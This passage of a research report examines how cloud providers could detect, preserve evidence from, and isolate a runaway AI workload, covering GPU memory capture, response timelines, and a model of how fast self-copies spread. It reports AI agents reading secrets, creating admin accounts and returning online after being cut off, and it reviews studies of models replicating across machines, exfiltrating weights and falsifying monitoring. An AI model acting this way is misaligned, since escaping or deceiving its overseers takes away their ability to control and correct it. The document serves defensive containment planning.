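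Something similar can happen among the GPUs that run a model. *Concordia* (2026) describes software that detects a failed GPU in about 10 milliseconds and recovers in about 1.5 seconds, while the other GPUs keep providing part of the service. If investigators froze one GPU to copy its memory, software like this might treat that GPU as failed and continue without it, so investigators would have to freeze all the GPUs together.

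### Which evidence disappears first

Digital investigators usually collect the shortest-lived evidence first, a rule known as the order of volatility. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapted it for AI systems. The table lists their nine kinds of evidence, starting with the one that disappears fastest.

| Evidence | Can investigators recover it? |
|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | Rarely, unless someone set up the tools beforehand |
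| The full text given to the model, including its instructions | If the software running the model logged it |
| Network traffic and agents' actions in progress | If someone was capturing the traffic |
| The server's main memory | In principle, but few tools can interpret the AI software's data |
| Logs of requests and replies | Usually, if they exist |
| Document collections that the model searches | Yes, but their contents keep changing |
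| Records of an agent's actions, and its saved notes | If the agent's software kept them |
| Model weights (the model's parameters) | Yes, for whoever holds them |
| Training data and the history of the model's development | Yes, but usually only for the developer |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that people harmed by an incident often can't get the evidence that best explains it, because the developer holds the weights and the training data. A cloud provider may have better access to some of this evidence than the victim. If a customer runs a whole model on a rented server, the weights are on the provider's hardware, though encryption may prevent the provider from reading them.

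Main memory can contain evidence that is not on disk. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) examines three programs for running language models on one's own machine. The researchers copied main memory during live chats because users' prompts and temporary settings often never reach the disk.

### Copying accelerator memory

While a model is running, GPU memory holds its weights and the key-value cache, a working record of the text it is processing. Ordinary forensic tools copy only the server's main memory. *A step in a new direction* (Bowen, Case and colleagues, 2024) presents tools that search main memory for traces left by Nvidia's driver, which can help show which programs used the GPU. The tools didn't recover the contents of GPU memory, and the paper notes that little forensic research on GPUs existed.

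Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the recovery of accelerator memory "largely aspirational" with current tools. This is probably too pessimistic for investigators who control the machine's operating system, because engineers already copy GPU memory to protect long-running jobs from breakdowns. Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues (2025), in *CRIUgpu*, explain how their tool does this on Nvidia's chips:

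1. The tool blocks new commands to the GPU and waits for current ones to finish. If this takes more than 10 seconds, it normally gives up and lets the programs continue.
2. It freezes the programs running on the ordinary processors. Otherwise, some of them would notice that the GPU had stopped responding and restart its work.
3. Nvidia's driver copies the GPU's memory into main memory, which needs enough free space to hold it.
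4. The tool saves everything to disk as a single copy.

Stoyanov and colleagues took 77 seconds on an H100, and 146 seconds on an older A100, to copy a training job using 54 gigabytes of GPU memory. For larger models, GPU memory often made up more than 90 per cent of the copy, so a tool that didn't copy it would miss most of the data. Copying time rose roughly in line with the number of GPUs. In a test with a smaller model, it rose from 13 seconds for one A100 to 55 seconds for four.

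Newer tools may be faster. *LooseLeaf* (2026) mentions one that loads saved data back into a GPU at nearly the full speed of the GPU's link to the rest of the server. Capturing evidence moves data in the opposite direction, but this speed suggests that the GPU needn't be the slow part.

Stoyanov and colleagues report that Modal was already using this copying method in 2025, so a provider that runs customers' programs in containers, as Modal does, may itself be able to copy GPU memory. If a customer rents a whole virtual machine, someone would have to run the tool inside it, because the tool works through the machine's operating system.

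Large models are harder to copy. *Foundry* (2026) reports that Nvidia's copying feature still doesn't support a form of memory sharing between programs, so it can't directly copy a model spread over several GPUs. Stoyanov and colleagues' multi-GPU tests used a small model, with a full copy on each GPU. The 140-gigabyte model described earlier needs two GPUs, so investigators might not be able to capture it this way. The feature also doesn't work on confidential machines, according to a reply in the Nvidia forum thread *Inquiry on Checkpointing on Confidential Computing*.

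Copies that the customer's software has already made for recovery may contain little evidence of what the system had been doing. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) describes Nvidia software that saves a model so that it can restart quickly after a failure. The software makes its copy before the model receives any requests, so the key-value cache contains none of the users' text. The copy can also omit the weights.

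Even a complete copy of the weights may not explain why a system behaved as it did. *FALC* (2026), a framework for AI forensics, notes that researchers have not yet evaluated whether methods for explaining a model's outputs can serve as forensic evidence. The weights can be more useful for a narrower question, such as whether someone stole the model.

### How long the copying takes

Copying time is roughly the amount of data divided by the transfer speed. Suppose each server has 160 gigabytes in GPU memory, 240 in main memory and 2,000 on a local disk, and can send 1 gigabyte a second to a separate evidence store. That rate is faster than the 0.7 gigabytes a second that Stoyanov and colleagues achieved on the H100. The table compares one server with a hundred that share a store able to receive 10 gigabytes a second.

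| Data on each server | One server | A hundred servers |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory, 160 GB | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 27 minutes |
| Main memory, 240 GB | 4 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Local disk, 2,000 GB | 33 minutes | 5 hours 33 minutes |
| Total, 2,400 GB | 40 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |

Copying the hundred servers one after another at 1 gigabyte a second would take investigators nearly three days. A faster evidence store would shorten the total, but not below 40 minutes, because each server's own connection would then be the limit.

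Copying the disks takes most of this time, and investigators can copy any separate disks after stopping the server. At AWS, they have to copy local disks before stopping the server or leave it running in quarantine.

Many of the hundred copies would also be nearly identical. If every server runs the same model, investigators need only one copy of its weights. They could isolate all hundred servers, capture the full memory of five, and stop the rest. Copying the five in parallel would take under seven minutes. The risk is that one of the other 95 held the only copy of an important password.

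### Whether to stop first or preserve first

The strongest reason to isolate a workload before collecting evidence is that an AI system may be able to copy itself. At 1 gigabyte a second, a 140-gigabyte model could be copied off the server in 2 minutes 20 seconds, while capturing the server's memory takes 6 minutes 40 seconds. If the provider left the network open during the capture, the model could be running somewhere else before the capture finished. AWS's evidence-first workflow makes more sense for a hacked web server, which usually can't copy itself to another company's servers.

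An agent cut off from the network could still delete files, including records of what it had done. Alert Logic advises customers worried about ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files, to stop the machine and then copy its disks.

Preserving evidence matters because stopping one machine may achieve very little. If the system has other copies, the first machine's memory may contain the only list of where they are. Responders who don't understand what they have stopped can also let it happen again. After responders who didn't know about the message board revoked the credentials of OpenAI's agents, the agents were back on the internet within four days. The evidence existed in that case, but losing it could have had the same effect.

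Cutting off a workload's network access first avoids most of the conflict between stopping it and keeping the evidence, because this blocks attacks on other companies and attempts to leave while keeping the memory available. AWS's *Containment* lists criteria from a NIST guide for choosing a response, including the potential damage, the need for evidence, the effect on services and how completely the measure works. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the 2012 edition of that guide, but the criteria are still sensible for an AI system.

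The provider should usually base its decision mainly on the potential damage. If the system can do serious harm only through the network, the provider can cut the connection and then copy the memory. If the system can do serious harm without the network, for example by destroying a hospital's records on the same machine, the provider should stop it immediately and accept the loss of the memory. The provider should also stop it immediately if it can't confirm within a few minutes that the connection is cut.

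A workload's memory is less valuable as evidence when the provider already has good logs and there is no sign of other copies. If there are other copies, responders should try to isolate all known copies at the same time, because any still running might detect that another has stopped communicating.

A provider that isn't sure it has the right machine has another reason to prefer quarantine. AWS's support site, re:Post, describes the company's automated network containment as reversible, with the machine left intact and running. An innocent customer would still suffer an outage, but the provider could end it by restoring the old network rules, and the customer's programs would still be in memory.

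## How fast and how complete isolation must be

Once a provider has decided to quarantine a machine, it can cut the machine off within minutes. Noticing the problem, finding the machine and agreeing to act usually take much longer. How much delay is acceptable depends on what the AI system can do in the meantime, and above all on whether it can start copies of itself elsewhere.

### Where the time goes

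A response has six stages, which overlap in practice. The table gives a fast and a slow example of each, mostly from cases described earlier.

| Stage | Question | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Is something wrong? | Minutes, from a log of launches or model calls | 11 days, for OpenAI's agents in July |
| Recognition | Is this the system someone is looking for? | Almost immediate, with an exact address and time | Four days, for Hugging Face's intruder |
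| Attribution | Whose account is it? | Seconds, if the provider's address records are in order | Days, if several resellers have to pass on the request |
| Decision | Should we stop it? | 30 minutes at most, under OpenAI's new rule | Up to 50 days, for Microsoft and Israel's defence ministry |
| Execution | Is it cut off? | Seconds to minutes | Five days or more, if an open connection survives on AWS |
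| Checking | Is anything left? | Minutes, for one machine | Six days, for the checkpoint OpenAI missed |

Microsoft's 50 days included an investigation, so the decision itself took less time. Still, it is fairly clear that stages software can complete alone take seconds or minutes, while stages that need a person's judgement or another company's answer take hours or days. Making the shutdown itself faster would therefore save very little time.

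The events of 19 July show how much harm a few hours' delay can allow. According to OpenAI, a security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In between, agents read the company's stored secrets (14:43), created an administrator account (16:48) and solved one of the test problems (17:34). Responders deleted the administrator account at 00:55 the next day, more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs.

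Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI's responders must now pause suspicious activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. On 19 July, this rule would have required a pause by 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the secrets. It might not have helped on 27 June, because responders who had traced the scanning to a test could have called it a false alarm.

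OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases. Some attacks, such as the two-minute LLMjacking campaign in May, are too fast for a shutdown that depends on a person.

### What counts as complete

Isolation is complete when no part of the system is running or able to restart. Quarantine alone isn't enough, because the programs keep running. Responders also have to stop the machine and remove whatever could bring the system back, such as a launch template, a working password or an account at another company.

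*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containment, which stops the AI system from operating freely, from threat neutralization, which removes it. A contained system may survive as a dormant copy. If responders lift the restrictions before finding that copy, they face roughly the same threat as before.

Nobody can remove every copy of an openly available model's weights, because anyone can download them again. Responders can still remove a particular system built on that model by removing its machines, instructions, saved files, credentials and accounts.

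A provider can check whether isolation is complete only on its own infrastructure. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that once a population of self-copying agents has escaped control, no single party can enforce a shutdown everywhere it runs.

### A simple model of copying

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose each copy of an AI system starts *a* new copies a day. Providers can find a share *c* of the copies, and remove each of those after *T* days. The rest last *S* days. The average copy then lasts *cT* + (1 − *c*)*S* days, and during that time it starts this many new ones:

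a × (cT + (1 − c)S)

If the result is above 1, each copy more than replaces itself and the number of copies keeps growing. If it is below 1, the copies eventually die out.

Suppose each copy starts one new copy every two days (*a* = 0.5) and undetected copies last 30 days. If providers find 90 per cent of copies and remove them after one day, the average copy lasts 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 days and starts 0.5 × 3.9 = 1.95 new ones. Undetected copies account for 3 of those 3.9 days. The table shows the results for other values.

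| Share of copies that providers can find | Instant removal | Removal after 1 day | Removal after 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.50 | 1.95 | 2.85 |
| 95% | 0.75 | 1.23 | 2.18 |
| 98% | 0.30 | 0.79 | 1.77 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

Providers need both speed and coverage to isolate a workload. Isolation fails if they find only 90 per cent of the workload, even if they remove that part instantly, or if they find all of it but take three days to remove it.

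Removing copies helps even when the result is above 1. With these numbers, the copies would double about every 1.4 days if nobody removed any before they had run for 30 days. Finding 90 per cent within a day lengthens the doubling time to roughly nine days, which gives investigators time to look for the rest. If they find 98 per cent within a day, the number of copies falls, but it takes about three weeks to halve.

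The model assumes that every new copy is equally likely to be one that providers can find. This assumption fails if hidden copies start more hidden copies, for example because they all run at a company that ignores abuse reports. Each hidden copy would then start 0.5 × 30 = 15 more, so hidden copies would keep multiplying no matter how many other copies providers found.

Monitoring results from Anthropic suggest this worry is realistic, although they concern simulated sabotage, not copying. According to Axios, half of 40 simulated attacks escaped detection in all ten trials. If every attack had a 50% chance of detection in each trial, probably none of the 40 would have escaped all ten. Some attacks were much harder to catch than others, and repeating the same check didn't help.

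The model also treats the copies as independent. If they share an account, an access key or a hosted model, a provider may be able to stop all of them with one action. One captured machine may also reveal where the others are. Growth will also slow if the system runs out of money or computers it can use. The formula describes averages, so a handful of copies may die out by chance even when the result is above 1.

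*Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) analyses a related case in which agents must ask permission to launch other agents. If each agent makes *b* requests, an approver contains the population only by granting less than 1/*b* of them. With ten requests each, an approver who refused 85 per cent would still allow an average of 1.5 new agents per agent. In simulations where each agent launched three others on average, a population that escaped control reached 100,000 in a median of 11 generations. Tolerating a population ten times larger would have allowed only about two more generations.

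A fixed limit on total launches contains the agents' spread even when each agent would otherwise more than replace itself. A provider's GPU quota is such a limit, but it applies to one account or project, so an operator with 50 accounts could have 50 quotas unless the provider has linked the accounts.

### Evidence that AI systems can copy themselves

AI agents have already obtained computing power in real incidents, including the DN42 and Modal cases. To copy itself fully, a system must also move its model and other programs to the new machine and start them there.

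Black, Stickland and colleagues divided a model's ability to self-replicate into obtaining resources, getting its weights out, setting up a copy and keeping the copy running. In 2025 they tested five leading models on the RepliBench tasks. They concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication but could already do many of the component tasks.

In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues tested whether an agent could break into a prepared machine, copy a model and its supporting software there, and get the copy to answer requests (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of attempts. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 per cent. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33 per cent, as did Qwen3.6-27B, an openly available model that ran on a single GPU.

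These rates leave out refusals, and GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied an openly available model instead. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself. In one test it spread from one machine to three more in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. The four machines were on three continents and came from three providers, so no single provider hosted the whole chain.

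That is about 54 minutes per copy, so the average copy would have to disappear within that time to stop the number from growing. But the researchers had prepared the targets, each with one easy security flaw and no defences. Outside the test, a system would have to keep finding suitable machines, and someone might be defending them.

Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work at Anthropic, studied cheap household devices such as television boxes in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They think small models may be months away from copying themselves across such devices, with the number doubling every few days. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried, and larger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning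 and its critics* (2026), critics object that the model controlling the experiments ran elsewhere and that the tests don't show self-replication.

If such a system spread to devices in people's homes, cloud providers could not switch those copies off. They could at most look for traffic between those devices and rented machines.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) noted in February that models had shown the ability to persist only in certain laboratory settings. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), published in October, calls the evidence on self-copying speculative and conflicting. It cites two 2025 studies, one by Black and colleagues, and notes that neither showed a system sustaining itself against realistic obstacles.

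Air and colleagues' results answer part of that objection, because their agents completed every step in one run. The team stopped the experiment after three copies, so it doesn't show how long the copies would have survived. In the model's terms, researchers now know something about how quickly an AI system can start copies under easy conditions, but much less about what share of the copies defenders would find or how long the rest would last.

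### What existing plans assume about finding the system

The Brown University paper of October 2026, by Colgan and colleagues, gives a reason why each rung of its ladder might fail.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Its developer or the company using it | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it and revoke its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | It has credentials that nobody knows about |
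| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on other companies' computers |
| 4 | Shut down the building | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, doesn't respond or has lost control |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Network companies and colocation operators | They miss one path, or the legal powers prove unsuitable |
| 6 | Cut the electricity | Utilities, grid operators or the government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

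The paper concentrates on a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware, so it assumes that someone can find the machines, though it lists locating the agent among the things that could go wrong. Colgan and colleagues warn in a footnote that shutting a system down is unlikely to work if it can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and order the shutdown. They add that some agents already seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. Their ladder is therefore most useful before a system starts spreading.

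In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) put more weight on early detection. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices, and recommend that governments track computing resources. They also found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

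RAND also ran four exercises in which current and former officials and analysts played the US president's security advisers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the scenario, which began with a cyberattack that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Participants learned only in the second round, set a week later, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Before that, they wanted to confront China if it had attacked but get its help if an AI system had escaped, and they could not do both.

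Participants thought it would make sense to isolate data centres the attackers might have compromised, whoever was responsible, but they would have needed to know which ones those were. They wanted a plan to identify, track and shut down compromised systems, and said the United States hadn't done the thinking or built the capabilities for one.

Gruetzemacher assumes the least about responders' ability to find the system. The framework leaves detection and verification out of scope, and its responses are meant to work even when both are poor. Its mildest measures affect at most one data centre. The next level can shut down whole cloud regions or networks, and the most extreme can cut power across a country or beyond. Because responders may not know which infrastructure the system depends on, Gruetzemacher expects they may have to disrupt infrastructure indiscriminately. Authorities can therefore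 act with less information if they accept more damage to everyone else.

Gruetzemacher also describes a short window after a capable system escapes, when it still depends on identifiable computers and has no backups elsewhere. A provider's ability to isolate one customer probably matters most during that window.

The proposed US AI Kill Switch Act would apply to developers of the most powerful AI systems, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026).

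### Is identification or decision the bottleneck?

On 27 June, OpenAI had already identified the workload but let it run, which is the best evidence that decisions are the bottleneck. Decisions could be even harder in a larger crisis. Colgan and colleagues point out that people may take too long to agree that they have lost control, and that a capable system could deceive them or falsify the monitoring they rely on.

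Identification matters even before anyone has a decision to make. OpenAI's agents were back on the internet for 11 days before the company noticed. In the RAND exercises, participants were ready to act but didn't know against whom. In the copying model, even an instant decision doesn't help enough if providers can find only 90 per cent of the copies. Colgan and colleagues also argue that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

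A cloud provider looking for someone else's system will have trouble identifying it more often than OpenAI did on its own computers. Poor identification also slows the decision to isolate. A manager who has an exact address and time can approve the quarantine of one machine, knowing that the provider can reverse it, but needs a much stronger reason to act on a list of 1,000 suspicious servers that are nearly all false positives.

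Providers could decide faster with fairly little effort by agreeing in advance what evidence is enough for a temporary quarantine, and by letting the person on duty order it. Identification is harder to speed up because much of it depends on victims, resellers and other providers, who may take days to reply.
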